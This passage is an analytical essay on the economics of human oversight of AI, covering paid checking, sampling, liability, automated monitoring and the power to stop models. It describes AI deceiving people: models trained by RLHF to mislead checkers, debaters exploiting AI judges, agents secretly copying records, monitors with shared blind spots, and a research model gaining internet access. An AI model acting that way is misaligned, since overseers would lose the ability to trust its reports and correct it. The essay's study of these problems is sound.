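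Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described people in this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

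Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, made a related criticism of laws that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect and, worse, that the promise of a human overseer can make officials and the public comfortable with a bad algorithm. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works.

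Later experiments, in which people often missed an AI's errors or rejected its right answers, mostly support Green's first point. The EU's rules partly address it, because an overseer with training, authority and support is in a better position than the bank employee. But Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to tell whether a company meets these duties, and lists abilities that range from using a stop button to interpreting outputs correctly. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button and a training course exist. Finding out whether the overseers notice faults takes much more work, because the inspector would have to plant some and count how many they catch.

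Detailed duties can also make the overseer easier to blame. If a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. That protects overseers who had time to follow the instructions, but those who didn't could be blamed for their employer's staffing decision.

Courts don't always punish everyone who signs. In a Delaware case in November 2026, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One was the local counsel, a lawyer in the state who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The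 decision seems fair to the local lawyer, but it also means his involvement had given the court little assurance about the brief.

Sign-off can be useful even if the signer doesn't check every output. A professional could refuse to sign until the company shows test results, a record of past errors and a working way to report new ones. This makes sense when an AI finds errors better than the professional does, because the professional's job is to judge the evidence about the AI. The professional must have real power to refuse, and this arrangement would employ far fewer people than checking and signing each output.

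### Who decides what people want

Being right about the facts doesn't give an AI or an expert the authority to decide what people should want. Suppose an operation would relieve a patient's pain but has a 2% chance of killing them. An AI may estimate that risk better than any surgeon, but whether the relief is worth the risk depends on how the patient feels about pain and death.

The patient makes this choice and isn't paid for it. A doctor may be paid to help the patient think it through, but an AI can also explain the options and ask what matters most to the patient. So the need for a human decision doesn't guarantee paid work for a human adviser.

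When a choice affects many people, it becomes political. Perrone reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee Utah's renewal programme, and that the head of the medical licensing board learned of it from the news. Doctors should have a say on how dangerous a wrong renewal is. But neither doctors nor AI specialists have special authority over how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper and easier renewals. Elected officials should decide that, and they can take advice from both groups.

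A few people can make a political choice that governs many cases. Florida's seven Supreme Court justices adopted a rule that covers every filing in the state's courts. A government could consult much more widely and still need little labour per case. Suppose it pays 1,000 citizens $200 each to spend a day discussing how many honest benefit claimants the government may investigate for each fraud it catches. That costs $200,000, or 20 cents per claim if the policy covers a million claims.

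There is more paid work when a person has to make a new value judgment in every case. A judge who sentences an offender weighs the harm done against the offender's circumstances, and many people would object to an AI doing this even if its sentences were more consistent. The number of judges needed then depends on the number of cases, however good AI becomes. But most office work isn't like this. For example, few people care whether a human approved their customs declaration.

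Some customers may pay extra for human attention. Catalini and colleagues expect visible human involvement to become a luxury that people pay for, as they do for live theatre. A patient might pay $100 for a doctor to decide on a prescription renewal that an AI would handle for $4. If the AI is at least as accurate, the patient is paying the other $96 for reassurance or company, and doctors would compete more on being pleasant to talk to than on catching errors.

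## Does paid checking also keep AI under human oversight?

Even where AI checks work better than people do, there may be another reason to pay people to look at it. AI might do things that nobody wants, and someone has to notice. Human oversight means that people can find out when an AI is behaving badly, and can then correct it or stop it. If firms already pay people to examine AI's work, they might be paying for oversight at the same time. The argument goes like this:

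1. Firms pay people to check AI's work because errors cost money.
2. These people will notice if the AI does something harmful or dishonest.
3. They or their employers can then have the AI corrected, or stop using it.
4. Ordinary business therefore pays for human oversight, and pays for more of it as firms use more AI.

Paid checkers have some advantages as overseers. They see AI doing real work, whereas a developer's tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A firm that catches its AI inventing figures can complain to the developer or switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem.

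Catalini and colleagues build a similar idea into their model. The time people spend steering and checking AI keeps it aligned with what people want, and if they stop while AI can do more than people can check, alignment decays. But they count all this time alike, so in their model an hour spent proofreading brochures protects the public as much as an hour spent looking for deception.

Firms also have less reason to pay for checks as AI improves. The importer was better off without its clerk once the AI made errors in only 2% of customs declarations. But a more capable AI can do more damage when something goes wrong, so the public may want oversight most when firms have the least reason to pay for it.

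### What buyers don't look for

A buyer mainly wants to know whether the product works, just as restaurant customers judge the food without inspecting the kitchen. Oversight also means checking how the AI made the product and whether anyone else got hurt.

Suppose the importer's AI starts listing leather shoes as rubber ones, which saves $300 in duty per shipment. Customs officers notice one false listing in a hundred, and then charge the importer the duty plus a $2,000 fine. On average, the importer gains $277 per shipment. An honest importer would want to correct the false listings, but it loses no money by not looking for them. The loss falls on taxpayers, who don't employ the clerk.

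Catalini and colleagues argue that people can use AI safely without understanding how it works, as long as they can verify its output. Their examples include protein folding and mathematical proofs. This seems right for a proof, which can do little harm if it is correct. But an AI agent with access to a company's computers could write an accurate report and also copy customer records somewhere they don't belong. Someone who read only the report would approve it without learning about the copied records.

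Harm can also appear long after the buyer has accepted the work. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could check its long-term side effects.

Buyers might pay for some information about how AI did the work. Catalini and colleagues expect them to pay more for output that comes with a tamper-evident record of which model made it, which tools and data the model used, and who approved it. Such a record could help an investigator find out what happened to the customer records. But someone has to read the record, and buyers will look mostly for risks to themselves.

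Some important AI work has no outside buyer. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to the Prime Minister that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and mentioned evidence that this is speeding up development (quoted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Customers see only the finished model, so their checks can't show what the AI did while helping to build it.

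### Why firms buy too little checking

When a firm checks its AI, other people benefit too. The firm may find a fault that other companies' AI shares, or develop a tool those companies can copy. Checking also protects people outside the firm from harm. Catalini and colleagues therefore describe checking as a public good, something that benefits many people whether or not they pay for it. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checks but receives only part of the benefit.

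In their model, a firm keeps adding checks until

κ′(v) = θ · (1 − τ) · N · ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more checking when the firm already does an amount v. On the right, N is the amount of work that AI does, and 1 − τ measures how far the AI departs from what people want. V is the total checking effort of all firms, and ∂s/∂V is how much a little more of it raises the share of AI's work that people can afford to verify. The product of N, 1 − τ and ∂s/∂V is the harm that a little more checking prevents, and θ is the share of that harm that the firm itself would have borne.

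Suppose each extra hour of checking prevents $500 of harm. The first hour each day costs $10, the second $20, the third $30 and so on, because the firm has to turn to busier and more expensive experts. A firm that bears all the harm (θ = 1) will buy 50 hours of checking a day. A firm that bears only 20% of the harm saves $100 per hour of checking, so it stops after 10 hours. The other 40 hours would have cost $12,200 and prevented $20,000 of harm.

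The true shortfall could be larger, because the formula assumes that one firm's extra effort changes the total as much as extra effort by every firm. In an industry with thousands of firms, one firm's checking barely changes what everyone can verify, so a selfish firm would ignore that benefit almost completely.

Competition can add to the problem. If buyers can't tell whether work was carefully checked, they won't pay extra for the checking, and sellers who check carefully lose business to cheaper ones.

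Governments can raise θ by making firms liable for the harm their AI causes, or by requiring them to insure against it. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 million causes $1 billion of harm, it bears at most 1% of the loss, even if it is legally liable for all of it.

Their paper also proposes a limit on how much AI work a firm may release, based on how much of it goes unchecked. Suppose a regulator tolerates 100 bad unchecked outputs a day. If 1% of outputs are bad and 80% go unchecked, the firm may release 12,500 a day. If it checks enough to cut the unchecked share to 40%, it may release 25,000. Under such a rule, firms would pay for oversight, because they would have to check more to sell more. But the regulator would need to know how often the AI goes against what people want, which is hard to measure if some bad outputs look fine.

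### What a 5% sample finds

Firms that can't afford to check everything usually check a sample. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a day, and people check a random 5% and catch 60% of the faults in that sample. They then have a 3% chance of catching any given fault.

If one output in 100 has a certain fault, that fault occurs 100 times a day. The checkers will catch about three cases a day, and they have a 95% chance of catching at least one on the first day. A fault that affects one output in a million occurs once every 100 days, and the checkers will take about nine years on average to catch it.

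In both cases, about 32 faults get through on average before the checkers catch one. The total loss is around $640 if each fault costs $20, which may be acceptable, but $320 million if each rare fault costs $10 million. So even a random sample that gives a good estimate of the ordinary error rate offers little protection against rare disasters.

The firm can do better if it knows which outputs can contain the rare fault. If only outputs that authorise large payments can cause the $10 million loss, and there are 100 of those a day, people could check all of them in less time than they now spend on the sample. They would then catch 60% of these faults instead of 3%. This doesn't help with disasters nobody has thought of.

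Sampling can also prevent faults if the people responsible for them fear getting caught. Suppose a supplier saves $10 on each output by skipping a safety step. If the chance of detection is 3%, skipping the step loses money on average when the penalty is more than about $333. This deterrent works only if the supplier can pay the penalty and doesn't know in advance which outputs the buyer will check. Penalties can't prevent mistakes the supplier doesn't know about, although they may encourage it to look for them.

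An AI has no money to lose, but its developer can train it to avoid the faults that checkers find. That training might work like a financial penalty, or it might teach the AI to produce faults that checkers miss.

### When human verdicts train the AI

Developers often train AI on people's judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This process rewards work that people approve of, so it reliably rewards good work only if people can tell good work from bad.

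Suppose an AI's answers are right half the time, and checkers approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65% of all answers. After the AI goes through more training, they approve 75%. The AI may have improved so that 70% of its answers are right. Or it may still be right half the time, but its wrong answers have become convincing enough that checkers approve 60% of them. An employer who tracks only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

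Wen and colleagues found the second kind of change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models that are small by current standards to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each result. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although the researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone. The share of wrong results that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. People with more time might have caught more errors, but paid checkers are often short of time too.

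AI judges have the same weakness. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also describe theoretical work by Voudouris and others on judges who make predictable mistakes. A dishonest debater could win by exploiting those mistakes. A varied jury might make that harder because its members would have different weaknesses.

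Carro and colleagues' own experiments give this idea some support. When similar AI judges discussed a debate, minority judges who started out right often gave up their answer, and did so more often than those who started out wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of more varied judges, though the AI judges' overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

Paid checking could become less effective as oversight, because firms can use their checkers' corrections to train the AI. A checker's verdicts today could then leave the AI with errors that the same checker finds harder to spot next year.

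A developer can guard against this by having people examine some outputs much more carefully and never using those verdicts in training. If 200 outputs a month get two hours each, the work takes 400 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. These closer checks would show whether ordinary checkers were starting to miss more.

### Oversight that developers have automated

At OpenAI, AI already does most of the monitoring of other AI. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers. The lowest uses activation probes, simple detectors that look for warning signs in a running model's internal numbers. Above it are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Humans respond after these four layers. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

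Little of this work seems to reach people. In about five months, an earlier version of the system, which used GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of sessions in which AI agents wrote code inside OpenAI. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from the company's own tests. None raised the most serious kind of alert.

If each alert took half an hour, people spent 500 hours on them, less than one full-time worker would work over that period. Spending one minute on each of 20 million sessions would have taken more than 330,000 hours, the work of nearly 400 full-time workers.

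Automation also makes sense for the firm with 10,000 outputs a day. Having people check its 5% sample costs $20,000 a day, at $40 per check. An AI monitor could read every output for $200 a day, at two cents each. Even if the monitor caught only 30% of rare faults, it would be ten times as likely as the sample to catch any given fault. The average wait to catch the one-in-a-million fault would fall from nine years to about 11 months.

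But the monitor would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one sound output in 1,000, people would have to look at 10 false alarms a day, or more than 3,000 for each rare fault it caught. After dismissing thousands of false alarms, they would still have to recognise the real fault. And if the monitor shared a blind spot with the AI it was watching, it might never flag the fault.

People also have to decide which models are safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Some of the testing behind these decisions is automated too, with OpenAI's strongest models continually testing the barriers meant to contain models during research.

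One developer wrote these documents about itself, but they suggest that human oversight of AI is becoming a job for a few specialists, whose workload depends on the number of models and alarms.

There may be good reasons to employ more of these specialists than companies do now. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But finding methods that do work takes research, which a clerk who checks declarations can't do.

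### The power to stop an AI

Much recent discussion of human control concerns the power to stop AI rather than the checking of its output. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control and will guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

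In November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes four safeguards. The first is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.

Overseeing an AI requires being able to tell when it is going wrong and being able to step in, but different people can provide these abilities. A clerk might read every declaration and have no authority to turn the AI off. A person who signs off on work may have no real chance to judge it, and a security guard can shut down a factory without knowing how to inspect its products. Stopping an AI takes very few people.

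Catalini and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets many outside researchers look for faults, a search no single company could match. But once other people have copies, the developer can't shut them all down.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is good evidence that a developer can act on a warning even when that is expensive, but it is no evidence that paid checking of output provides the warning, because the problem arose in research, before there was a product for customers to check.

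Someone also has to be willing to order the AI to stop. Suppose stopping it for an hour to investigate an alarm would cost a company $2 million, and there is a 1% chance that the AI is about to cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the public would want the company to stop the AI. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is $1 million, so it can expect to save money by letting the AI run. Each hour of stopping also costs more for a company that no longer employs anyone who can do the work without AI, which makes the power to stop worth less to it.

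Governments can pay for oversight that companies have too little reason to buy. The latest British Budget put another £500 million towards testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of that money will pay people to examine AI, but their jobs won't depend on a buyer deciding that each check is worth the price.
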